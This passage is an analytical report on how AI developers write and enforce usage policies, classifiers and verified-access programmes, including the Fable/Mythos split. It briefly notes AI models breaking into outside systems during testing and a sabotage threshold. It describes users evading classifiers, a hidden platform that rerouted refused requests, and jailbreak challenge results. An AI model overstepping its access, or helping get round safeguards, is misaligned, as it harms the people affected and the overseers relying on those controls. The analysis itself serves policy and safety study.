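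Anthropic exempts work that doesn't include a recommendation, such as explaining how a medical condition develops, doing internal research, or helping a patient understand a diagnosis a doctor has already given. Where the law allows, users can also skip human review of some decisions that are entirely in the person's favour: paying an insurance claim, approving care a clinician has ordered, or granting a healthcare service or public benefit. Approving only part of a claim still requires review.

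The 2026 policy also introduced requirements for six kinds of physical action, which apply when equipment acts on Claude's output without human approval. The equipment might:

- move a vehicle or robot through a space where people may be present;
- apply force that could injure someone;
- control hazardous energy or materials;
- act on a person's body, for instance by adjusting the dose of a drug;
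- control safety systems, such as fire suppression or locks that could trap someone;
- run an industrial process in which a fault could hurt workers or the public.

A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. Any limits on speed, force, temperature or dose must work independently of the model, so that a robot arm will not exceed its speed limit even if Claude instructs it to. Household devices are exempt if they stay within the manufacturer's safety limits and could at worst cause discomfort or inconvenience.

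### The landlord's thirty applications

The landlord from the first section may use Claude to rank his applicants, but only if he meets the conditions for housing. He or another qualified person must review the ranking before he rejects anyone. Glancing at the top three names would hardly count as a meaningful review, since an applicant whose payslip Claude misread is more likely to be near the bottom. He must also tell all applicants, including those he rejects, that he used AI.

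It is less clear whether he is qualified to do the review. He may have relevant experience from letting flats for twenty years, or he may be renting out a late parent's house for the first time.

If he had asked Claude only to mark the applicants who earn at least three times the rent, the high-risk requirements would not apply, because Anthropic exempts fixed formulas that leave no room for judgement. The ban on discrimination and any housing laws would still apply. But he asked for a ranking from most to least reliable, which requires judging each person. That comes close to scoring people on their trustworthiness without their knowledge or consent, which Anthropic prohibits for everyone. If he doesn't tell the applicants, he has failed to meet a condition and arguably broken that prohibition too.

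If the landlord uses tenant-screening software that runs on Claude, the policy binds both him and the software company. Anthropic does not require anyone in either case to explain the ranking to a rejected applicant or hear an appeal. Applicants who want an explanation or an appeal would have to rely on the law.

### How other developers' policies compare

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) covered the landlord's situation in a single line, which prohibited automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including housing, education and employment. That version applied from 29 October 2025 until *Usage policies* (2026) replaced it on 20 November 2026. In the new version, OpenAI promises users as much control as possible over how they use its tools and warns that anyone who breaks or circumvents its rules may lose access or face other penalties.

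OpenAI's 2025 policy banned political campaigning and lobbying, a few weeks after Anthropic had dropped its general ban on both.

Google had no ban on political campaigning when Klyman examined its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy in April 2024. It did prohibit tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and, like Anthropic and OpenAI, it restricted legal and financial advice.

Klyman's survey gives a broader view of the industry at that time. He started with a list of developers and looked for binding use restrictions in their terms of service, their licences and any separate documents these referred to. He then read each of the 30 policies line by line and listed every distinct use that at least one of them prohibited, 127 in all. Finally, he went back through the policies and recorded which of the 127 uses each one prohibited.

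Misinformation and harassment were the most common subjects, each explicitly prohibited in 26 policies. Privacy violations and harm to children each appeared in 21. Only nine policies prohibited political content, eight restricted medical advice, and seven mentioned weapons. Anthropic had the longest list, with 69 prohibited uses, followed by Cohere and OpenAI with 46 each. The Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had only six.

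Fewer than a quarter of the use policies mentioned weapons, although weapons are central to safety frameworks. The counts measure wording more than strictness, because Klyman recorded a prohibition only if a policy used nearly the same language as the category. All 30 policies also had a general ban on illegal content, which would cover many weapons. A short policy with a broad ban can prohibit as much as a long one, though it gives users less idea of where the limits are.

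### From detection to suspension

Enforcement begins before a model's release. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company tests each new model on requests that clearly violate the usage policy, on ambiguous requests and on long conversations. Claude models grade the answers, and people check the grading. Outside specialists in subjects such as terrorism and child safety also try difficult prompts to find weaknesses in the policy.

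After release, classifiers check conversations as they happen, each for a particular kind of violation. If one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to the system prompt, the background text that guides Claude's behaviour, to steer the answer away from harm. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic blocks the answer completely, though a block does not in itself mean that the user has broken a rule.

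If violations continue, the company can send a warning, slow or limit access, or suspend or close the account. OpenAI takes similar steps. According to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026), ChatGPT may warn people who seek child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI may suspend them temporarily or, after repeated violations, remove them permanently.

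Some misuse shows up only across many conversations, as when someone writes thousands of flattering posts about a politician under invented names. For some risky kinds of use, Anthropic therefore summarises each interaction and analyses the summaries together. Its investigators also look for unusual spikes in account activity and follow hacker forums.

Developers now publish some enforcement results. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. This shows that bans are routine, but not how many offenders went unnoticed or how many bans were mistakes.

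Case reports give more detail about far fewer people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company banned a group of accounts that promoted a supposed Israeli think tank, whose index of "sovereignty" favoured Russia. The campaign seems to have reached relatively few people. When Klyman did his survey, developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies. Outsiders can now learn considerably more, but the companies still choose which cases to describe.

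Stricter enforcement also has drawbacks. A company has to watch its users more closely, which puts their privacy at risk. The company may also punish researchers who attack models to find their weaknesses. Klyman cites a study of seven major developers, none of which gave such researchers a comprehensive exemption. Anthropic's current policy allows researchers to bypass its safeguards only with prior authorisation.

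### Users who hide their purpose

A use restriction is easy to evade if the user can describe a forbidden project as a permitted one. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people do not announce plans to kill everybody with a biological weapon (Engadget, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*).

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which life scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. It does not name the scientists, their institutions or their countries, and it does not claim that the scientists intended harm. The scientists had got around Anthropic's restrictions on where people may use Claude, and some also obscured the nature of their research.

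In the first case, in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which can cause severe pain and fever for weeks, to study how it spreads and evades the immune system. Similar research could lead to better vaccines, and the application suggested that civilians were behind it, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic later found that Claude had helped edit documents from the same research. Those documents described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function rather than a gain.

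Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher relied on two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these two models had given limited, mostly clerical help.

Claude gave much more help in the third case. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers did not intervene because the proposal focused on weakening a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it.

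The last two researchers were redesigning venoms and toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes, and met little resistance. One worked with Claude on progress reports for a national research programme and told it to describe the substances vaguely. Anthropic had designed its biological classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, but these researchers were experts working on new compounds.

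Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for violating its rules on supported regions, so it did not need to establish what the research was for. Those rules would not have given it grounds to ban a scientist doing identical work in a country where it offers Claude.

Deception can be just as hard to spot when the subject is not technical. The September report also describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps, on which Claude played thousands of people looking for a partner. Over two weeks in April 2026, these invented people talked to at least 25,000 users, who had been promised human company. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and Claude could not tell from any single conversation that the user was paying under false pretences.

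Anthropic concluded from the biological cases that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work, and so cannot allow all beneficial research while stopping harmful research. It now thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, also called for giving access only to trusted researchers.

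Checking users makes it harder for them to lie about who they are, but it may not reveal what their work is ultimately for, which they may not know themselves. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Excluding whole institutions would also affect much harmless work. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

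The bird flu case supports a more modest defence of use restrictions. The classifiers kept the project away from the models that would have helped it most, but they did not uncover the researcher's purpose or stop the project.

### Use the developer cannot see

While investigating the chikungunya application, Anthropic found a platform that would normally have handled such a request. It served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists. Its operator sent their requests through computers in the United States to hide where they came from, and used a service with zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep customers' requests and answers. This left Anthropic with little to examine afterwards. If Claude was likely to refuse a question, the platform could send it to a competitor's model instead. Claude had written much of the code for later versions of this feature, because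 the operator presented the task as a way to deal with needless refusals.

In May 2026 Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with other companies to take down the networks that carried the traffic, but the operator was back within days. A few weeks later it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities, while its customers still reached Claude through partners that kept no data.

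Resellers create another problem for a system that punishes accounts. The orthopoxvirus application came from a reseller's account that looked like a single user but served more than a dozen unrelated customers. The account's owner may also have done nothing wrong. In another case from the September report, criminals stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

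Legitimate intermediaries can also weaken enforcement. Cloud providers sell access to models from several developers, each with its own rules. When Klyman compared the policies, Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven companies, including Amazon itself. Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six on fewer than 60 per cent of the 127 categories. To enforce them all, Amazon would have had to apply several quite different sets of rules, or apply the strictest rule in each category to every model. Klyman found little evidence that cloud providers and similar platforms were filtering requests to enforce the developers' policies.

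Even with direct access, a developer sees only part of how its model is used. If the landlord uses Claude himself, Anthropic may have a record of the applications and the ranking, but it cannot tell from this whether he reviewed the ranking carefully or told the applicants about it. Nor can it tell whether a doctor checked a diagnosis or a manager reviewed a dismissal. Developers can detect many prohibited requests, but they largely rely on users to meet the conditions for high-risk uses as promised.

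Many businesses will follow use restrictions. A bank or a large letting agency has lawyers and a reputation to protect, which is why Klyman expected business users to comply even where enforcement was weak. For the others, developers have begun to regulate intermediaries. Anthropic prohibits unauthorised resale of access to Claude. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required its approval for services that let other people use its models directly, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). Building a model into a company's own app does not by itself require approval.

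An approval rule gives a developer clear grounds for closing an unapproved service, but the developer still has to find the service. The virology platform was already violating Anthropic's rules on supported regions and gained access anyway. Anthropic also argues that access to advanced biology requires at least basic data retention so that it can identify misuse. This would make some evasion easier to detect, but it would reduce confidentiality for customers who have good reasons to want it. Limiting the requirement to the most dangerous subjects would affect fewer of these customers, since a law firm reviewing contracts, for example, could still ask for no records to be kept.

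### Rules the company can rewrite

Anthropic has changed its political rules substantially in little more than two years. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) banned using Claude to promote a candidate, a party or a position on a political issue, or to lobby officials. In September 2025 the company narrowed the ban, saying in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that users had complained the old rule got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. The new rule focused on deception, disruption of democratic processes, and the targeting of voters. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that in November 2026 Anthropic also dropped the blanket ban on personalised vote targeting.

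Anthropic removed journalism from its list of high-risk uses at the same time. In 2024 it had required a qualified professional to review articles that a business generated automatically for the public. A publisher may still want an editor to read them, but Anthropic's high-risk rules no longer require this.

Protection for rental applicants under Anthropic's policy became less certain and then stronger, though applicants had no say in any version. The 2024 policy required human review of decisions about housing and told businesses to disclose their use of Claude to "customers or end users". In August 2025 Anthropic said that the high-risk requirements applied only to output meant for consumers, and not to dealings between businesses, which made it doubtful that they covered a company that ranked tenants for a letting agency. The 2026 version removes most of that doubt, since it covers anyone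 who uses Claude to rank rental applications and requires disclosure to the people concerned.

A developer can also make exceptions. Since at least June 2024, Anthropic has reserved the right to agree on different restrictions with certain government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate. OpenAI reportedly went further in January 2024 by deleting its policy's ban on "military and warfare" uses. Klyman describes the deletion as a way to make partnerships with militaries easier.

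There are good reasons to let developers revise their rules. Few people in 2024 would have thought to write safety requirements for a language model that controls factory equipment, and the original ban on political content prevented some useful work. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep earlier versions online, so anyone can check what has changed. Anthropic gave a month's notice of its 2025 changes and five weeks' notice in 2026. This compares well with its handling of the security standard for Claude Opus 4, which it narrowed eight days before applying it.

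Notice of a rule change gives customers time to adapt or leave. It does less for people outside the agreement, who cannot hold the developer to the old rule or choose another provider. A use restriction protects them only as long as the developer is willing to keep it.

### Harm without an offending user

A usage policy sets rules for the people who use a model, but in 2026 some AI models entered real outside systems during their developers' own testing. Anthropic reported three of these incidents on 30 July. No customer had asked for the intrusions, so there was no account to warn or suspend.

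Anthropic makes users responsible for what their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks largely on their own, do through tools, browsers and connected systems. That is fair when the user has been careless, but much less so when the user gave a sensible instruction and had no way to predict the result. For example, a small business might ask an agent to tidy up its customer database, and the agent might delete records that belong to someone else.

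Klyman raises a related objection about rules on self-harm material. Holding users responsible makes sense if they spread such material maliciously. But someone who turns to a model while thinking of suicide is the person the rule is meant to protect, and closing their account may do nothing to help.

Developers can avoid part of this problem by regulating how people set up a model as well as what they want from it. Anthropic's rules for physical equipment do this. A stop button and an independent limit on force protect a factory worker whether the danger comes from a malicious operator, a badly worded instruction or a mistake by Claude. Human review similarly guards against errors in the landlord's case, since the landlord may not want to discriminate but could still receive a ranking based on a misread payslip.

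These requirements apply to customers, but a developer testing an unreleased model needs its own controls. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI introduced compulsory monitoring of models in training. This monitoring depends on what the model can do and would be needed even if every customer followed the usage policy.

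## How the two depend on each other inside a company

A developer that promises to keep its model from helping with biological weapons has to find the people who want such help. The staff who enforce its use policy already look for them, and Anthropic built its safety framework partly on this enforcement work. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) reproduces the company's ordinary ASL-2 standard, which required Anthropic to enforce an acceptable use policy restricting at least catastrophic and other highly harmful uses, and to train its models to refuse requests for them. ASL-3 kept these measures and added stronger classifiers, closer monitoring and rewards for people who report weaknesses.

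### Use rules inside a safety framework

Anthropic's current framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still connects the two. For models that could help amateurs make known weapons, it recommends that developers restrict the model's behaviour, quickly detect and act on violations of their use policies, or both. Developers also need a strong case that attackers cannot reliably get around these measures.

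In its 2025 report, Anthropic assumed that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so detecting the misuse and closing the account in the first few days could still stop the project. The company conceded that its protection was weaker when a little guidance would be enough. Detection also came too late for some victims of the 2025 espionage campaign.

The sabotage threshold in Anthropic's framework depends partly on how a model is used, since it applies only to systems that people rely on heavily. Suppose engineers at an AI company approve every change a model proposes to their training code, and a year later let the same model make changes overnight. The model would score the same on every test, but it might now meet the threshold.

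To notice this, the company needs records of what its staff use the model for and which permissions they have given it. Anthropic thinks the threshold may later apply to systems in governments and other high-stakes settings. A developer would find it much harder to judge how much a ministry depends on its model than how much its own engineers do.

Anthropic also expects that developers at the threshold for automated research will probably need a usage policy for their own staff, along with controls that stop employees and contractors from getting around it. The controls should cover even the chief executive and the engineers with the most access. Internal tools often have fewer restrictions than public products, and an account ban does little to stop someone who administers the accounts. Anthropic recommends these measures to the industry but does not promise to adopt them. It does promise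 that its Responsible Scaling Officer will review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the framework.

The use policy gives the framework's safeguards legal force in return. Anthropic prohibits users from intentionally bypassing its products' built-in restrictions without prior authorisation. A virologist may be free to ask why her cultures will not grow, but if a classifier blocks the question, disguising it to get an answer may break the policy.

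### Blocks that go beyond the use policy

Anthropic's use policy does not ban ordinary virology, but from June 2026 a virologist with an ordinary account could not get help with her cultures from Claude Fable 5, then the company's most capable public model. A classifier detected that the question was about biology and passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered it. Anthropic told users whenever this happened. It called the switch a "fallback" and argued that an answer from a weaker model was far better than a refusal.

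Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help. Harmless and harmful work in biology can look alike. Scientists grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic therefore deliberately set its classifier to block a wide safety margin of questions that were very likely harmless, along with the dangerous ones. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

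The launch drew a swift backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. In August Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, retrained it, and measured about 85 per cent fewer fallbacks on biology. People could now ask Fable 5 about their lab results or symptoms, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so the update helped patients and students far more than virologists.

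This friction is why Anthropic tells users in its usage policy that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". A user who sees a block cannot tell whether she asked for something forbidden or only came close to a subject the company guards.

The biology classifiers follow from the framework's weapons thresholds, but the framework has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic added hacking classifiers to Fable 5 on the grounds that models of this class could make attacks much cheaper and easier. Whether or not a threshold led to a classifier, it may interrupt security testing that the use policy allows because the system's owner has agreed to it.

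### Why most flags point at harmless people

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly flag harmless people if malicious ones are rare. Suppose a hypothetical service has one million users, of whom ten are malicious. If its classifier flags 99 per cent of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it will flag about ten malicious users and about 1,000 harmless ones.

- Malicious users flagged: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
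- Harmless users flagged: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The classifier flags about 1,010 people, of whom only ten, or 1 per cent, are malicious. Better detection barely helps, because the classifier misses only 0.1 malicious users on average. Reducing false alarms helps more, but even if they fell by 90 per cent, over nine in ten flagged users would still be harmless.

The false alarms would also fall unevenly across users. Someone planning holidays will almost never set off a biology classifier, while a virologist may do so every day. If the service has 2,000 virologists and they account for 900 of the thousand false alarms, the classifier wrongly flags 45 per cent of them, even though its error rate across all users is only 0.1 per cent. Waiting for a second or third flag before acting would not help a virologist, because she will keep asking about the same virus.

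A company in this position cannot treat a flag as proof, because banning everyone the classifier flagged would remove about a hundred legitimate users for each malicious one. Withholding a single answer does less damage than a ban, so a company can reasonably do it on much weaker evidence. It can then look at the account's other activity before deciding whether anyone has broken the use policy.

### What the classifier tests found

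Error rates depend heavily on which questions a developer counts. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, cites a rate of around 0.5 per cent of queries wrongly refused by Constitutional Classifiers, the type that Anthropic uses for ASL-3. The rate on specialist questions can be far higher. In an experiment that Anthropic described in its 2025 report, a classifier wrongly blocked 17.9 per cent of a set of difficult but harmless biology questions. Retraining the classifier to resist new attacks cut the attacks' success rate from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent, but raised the share of these harmless questions it blocked to 21.5 per cent.

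Before releasing its first ASL-3 model, Anthropic ran the new classifiers on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions for expert virologists that leaves out some clearly hazardous information. The classifiers blocked 72.3 per cent of the questions or the model's answers to them. Anthropic reported this as evidence of good coverage, since it wanted the classifiers to catch a broad range of risky biology. The figure also suggests that a virologist with a legitimate question of the same kind was more likely to be blocked than answered.

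The classifiers did make misuse considerably harder. In a public challenge, Anthropic invited people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an earlier version of the classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Anthropic estimated that those four each spent at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. The answers people extracted also tended to be less detailed than those of an unprotected model. Anthropic also ran an automated test of the classifiers it was preparing to release. It combined 25 harmful biology questions with known methods of attack to produce about 10,000 test cases, and the classifiers blocked 99.7 per cent of them.

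The public challenge is weaker evidence about the released system because Anthropic used smaller classifiers in its products and aimed for fewer false alarms. It acknowledged that both changes could make the classifiers less robust. The automated test used known attacks, and a determined attacker may invent a new one. Anthropic predicted that an effective jailbreak that worked across the whole subject would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. It relied on finding such jailbreaks quickly, by offering up to $26,000 to people who reported them and having contractors watch public forums and black markets. It could train a new classifier in under an hour and test it in another one or two, but deploying it sometimes took days.

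Fable 5's classifiers covered more subjects. Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours in a reward programme without finding a jailbreak that worked across a whole subject. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards such a jailbreak in a brief initial trial. One external partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner used any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Because the test used single requests, it is weaker evidence of how the model would respond to an attacker who persists through a long conversation.

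The safeguards that provided this protection also interrupted harmless work. According to Anthropic's early figures, they intervened in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Most users were unaffected, but even a rate below 5 per cent could mean thousands of interrupted sessions in every million, and most of these would affect users whose work involves biology or security.

### One model with two names

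On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that both used the same underlying model. They differed in their safeguards, so Mythos 5 answered many cybersecurity questions that Fable 5's classifiers would have sent to Opus 4.8.

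In September Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos to version 5.1. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes them as one model "with different levels of safeguards". Mythos 5.1 was stronger in biology than its predecessor but, by the company's tests, still fell short of the next threshold in the framework, so Anthropic kept the existing restrictions on research biology. It relaxed the restrictions on cybersecurity, so Fable 5.1 users could now look for vulnerabilities in software but not write code that exploits them.

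Users of Claude Code could expect about 60 per cent fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of this reduction came from a change in what Anthropic allowed, so the figure does not measure the classifiers' accuracy alone. Requests for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission in order to find weaknesses, still went to a weaker model.

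Because the two products share one model, the gap between their scores gives a rough measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a smaller gap for the November versions on a set of scientific tasks, 75.3 per cent against 74.6, and attributes such gaps to the tasks where Fable's safeguards take effect. These averages don't show how much the effect varies between users. A physicist may never notice the safeguards, while a penetration tester may find Fable of little use for the main part of the job.

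Under this arrangement, Anthropic can still use a capability threshold to determine that the model needs protection, but it no longer has to choose one level of protection for everyone, as it would with a single release. It must instead decide who gets which version, which it does through verification.

### Verified access for security work

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program originally offered one level of access to the company's Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026 the company split the program into three tiers and added Mythos. The table summarises the tiers as described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

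| Tier | What it unlocks | Who can apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, finding and confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, simulating attackers, developing exploits and other offensive tools | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers; research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 |

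Most companies that run critical infrastructure belong in the first tier, because defending a power grid does not require permission to attack one. All three tiers exclude mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Verification removes some of the blocks that go beyond the usage policy, but it does not permit anything the policy forbids. Anthropic warns approved users that its classifiers may still interrupt work their tier allows.

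The checks become stricter with each tier. An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation that wants Red Team Access must state that it checks its staff's backgrounds and controls the devices they use, and it must replace its access keys at least every seven days. A penetration testing firm can show that it belongs to a recognised professional body or has found a publicly credited vulnerability. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. The company aims to decide on applications for the lowest tier within two days and for the second within two weeks, but second-tier decisions were taking longer because of high demand.

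Several of these conditions address ways people have evaded use restrictions before. Criminals can steal an approved company's key, but a key that expires in a week is less useful to them. An approved company needs separate approval to use its access to serve customers, which should make it harder to run a hidden platform like the one that served dozens of virologists. Anthropic also requires participants to let it retain data to look for misuse, although some customers with an existing exemption may go without data retention for now.

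In the hypothetical service, verification would help as much as a large improvement in the classifier. If all 900 wrongly flagged virologists proved who they were and the company exempted them, about 100 false alarms would remain beside the ten true ones. The share of flagged users who were malicious would rise from one in a hundred to about one in eleven. This assumes that no malicious user passed the check. A single state-backed team with real credentials could pass it and do more harm than the other nine malicious users combined.

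### Verified access in biology, and OpenAI's programmes

Biologists waited longer for their version. The blocks took effect when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, and the company expected to admit some biomedical researchers to an exemption programme "in the coming weeks". In August, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, people working in biology and chemistry could still use only the Opus models, apart from the first few participants in a programme that the company was developing with the US government.

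The Life Sciences Verification Program now gives approved professionals a version of Mythos with safeguards designed for biological research. Anthropic keeps the other safeguards in place, so a biologist does not also gain the ability to write exploits. By November, researchers could apply through the program for access to Mythos 5.2. This is the most direct remedy for the virologist, provided Anthropic is willing to approve her institution.

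OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for security specialists, in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The company's framework requires it to reduce the risks of a High model before deployment. Limiting the most sensitive abilities to people it has checked is one way to do this while still giving defenders access.

For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges there that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. The program's application form, *Trusted access for biology research*, lists approved uses including vaccine development, analysis of biological data, laboratory support and supervised teaching. Applicants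 must also confirm that they have measures such as channels for reporting misconduct and basic controls against insiders abusing their access. These are institutional measures, so the virologist could not confirm them on her own behalf.

### The case for checking users

Wybitul made the general argument for such programmes in 2025. If a model's response depends only on the text, a malicious user can describe herself in the same way as a legitimate one. An identity check or a biosafety certificate is much harder to fake. He proposed that developers sort sensitive answers into categories by subject and risk, and set the verification required for each. In his example from pathogen biology, anyone could get basic knowledge, protocols for gene editing would require an identity check, and a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise would require a biosafety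 certification.

He distinguished two uses of verification. In the first, a developer requires it only for requests that it would otherwise refuse. Legitimate users lose nothing, because they can either accept the refusal or prove who they are and get an answer. If the checks keep out nearly all attackers, this adds little danger. In the second, a developer requires verification for answers that it now gives to everyone. That makes it harder for an attacker to assemble a dangerous project from innocent-looking questions, but some honest users will face a new obstacle.

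Wybitul estimated the size of that obstacle for biology. Using Anthropic's published data on how people use Claude, he calculated that even a badly designed system that demanded verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries. Leading models had already outscored 94 per cent of the experts on one test of practical virology knowledge, so he thought the obstacle was justified.

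The first argument is strong if the developer would have blocked the same requests anyway. But if verified access makes broad blocks easier to defend, a company may block more than it otherwise would, and honest users then lose something. Fable 5 can be read either way. Anthropic blocked almost all biology while promising a programme that most biologists could not yet join, but without such broad blocks it might have released the model later, or to fewer people. The 0.85 per cent is also an average over all users, and nearly all of that burden would fall on people who work with pathogens, as with the false alarms in the example.

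### Cost, privacy and who decides

Wybitul put the one-time cost of an identity check at under two dollars per user. Anthropic's higher tiers are much more demanding, because they require a testing firm to change how it manages its accounts and devices. A small firm without recognised accreditation or a publicly credited vulnerability must also have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and supply recent evidence of its work. These conditions are reasonable for people who will be writing exploits, but a large bank can meet them far more easily than a new company with a single talented tester.

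Verification also ties a person's identity to a record of their questions. Wybitul warned of surveillance and leaks, and recommended clear privacy policies and methods of analysis that reveal less about individuals. The risk is considerable in these fields because a security team's questions may describe flaws it has not yet fixed. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Mythos by default, but promises to log human access to the data and not to train new models on it. It is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the data on infrastructure the customer controls and leaves any human review to the customer by default. This would protect a company's secrets better, but it doesn't help individuals who lack such infrastructure.

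Independent researchers have the fewest options. They can get Defense Access and use it to analyse malware or confirm a vulnerability, but Anthropic reserves Red Team Access for organisations, however experienced the individual. Access also depends on location. At release, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the government to expand access abroad. Wybitul had anticipated part of this problem, noting that some countries have no equivalent of the certificates a developer might require. He suggested that developers work with regional authorities and, in the meantime, approve researchers from those countries by hand. Manual approval is fairer than excluding them, but slower and harder to do consistently.

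The most difficult objection is that the developer's criteria for access, though each has a sensible purpose, together give a private company wide discretion over who may do advanced security work with its models. Anthropic considers what an organisation does, whether it can verify this, and whether a government could compel the organisation to hand over its access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days.

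Anthropic also competes with some of the companies that need its approval. It sells Claude Security, a product that runs on Mythos and scans software for vulnerabilities. For now, other companies can apply to build defensive products on the programme's models only if their customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. This limit has a good safety reason, because an open-ended product could give powerful abilities to people nobody has checked, but Anthropic may also profit from it.

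In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) argue that developers should not run such systems alone. They observe that safety frameworks and regulations set out developers' duties as models become more capable, but contain little about who may then use those abilities. Their scheme has three tiers, from openly available models for learning to the most capable systems, which only vetted organisations could use, under recorded and accountable conditions. Developers can assign models to tiers quickly, but nobody checks their decisions. Laws carry more authority but are slow and coarse. Toh and Jain therefore prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, to define the tiers and govern access to them.

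Their criticism applies less to the verification programmes than to the frameworks, since Anthropic's tiers are rules about who may use an ability. The point about independence still holds. The US government helps review the highest tier, which provides an outside check, but it is one country with its own interests in who can find flaws in the world's software. An international body would have fewer such conflicts, but it would have to judge thousands of applications from unfamiliar applicants, and some of them, such as a hospital under attack, could not wait months for a decision.

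## Deciding which rule should cover a risk

A developer decides whether an ability is dangerous before checking who may use it. It makes most of these decisions when it writes its safety framework, because a risk left out of the framework gets no capability threshold and is usually covered by the usage policy.

In April 2025 OpenAI published the criteria it uses. It tracks a capability, which means testing for it and preparing safeguards in advance, only if the risk is:

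- plausible, so that OpenAI can trace a path from the capability to severe harm;
- measurable, with tests that closely follow the potential for that harm;
- severe, meaning that it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage;
- net new, in that nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021;
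- instantaneous or irremediable, so that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to put it right.

These criteria keep some grave dangers off the list. OpenAI does not track nuclear and radiological weapons, for example. It puts them in a research category for dangers it cannot yet measure rigorously or has not studied enough. It says it would work out stronger safeguards with the US government because some of the information is classified.

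### Four tests

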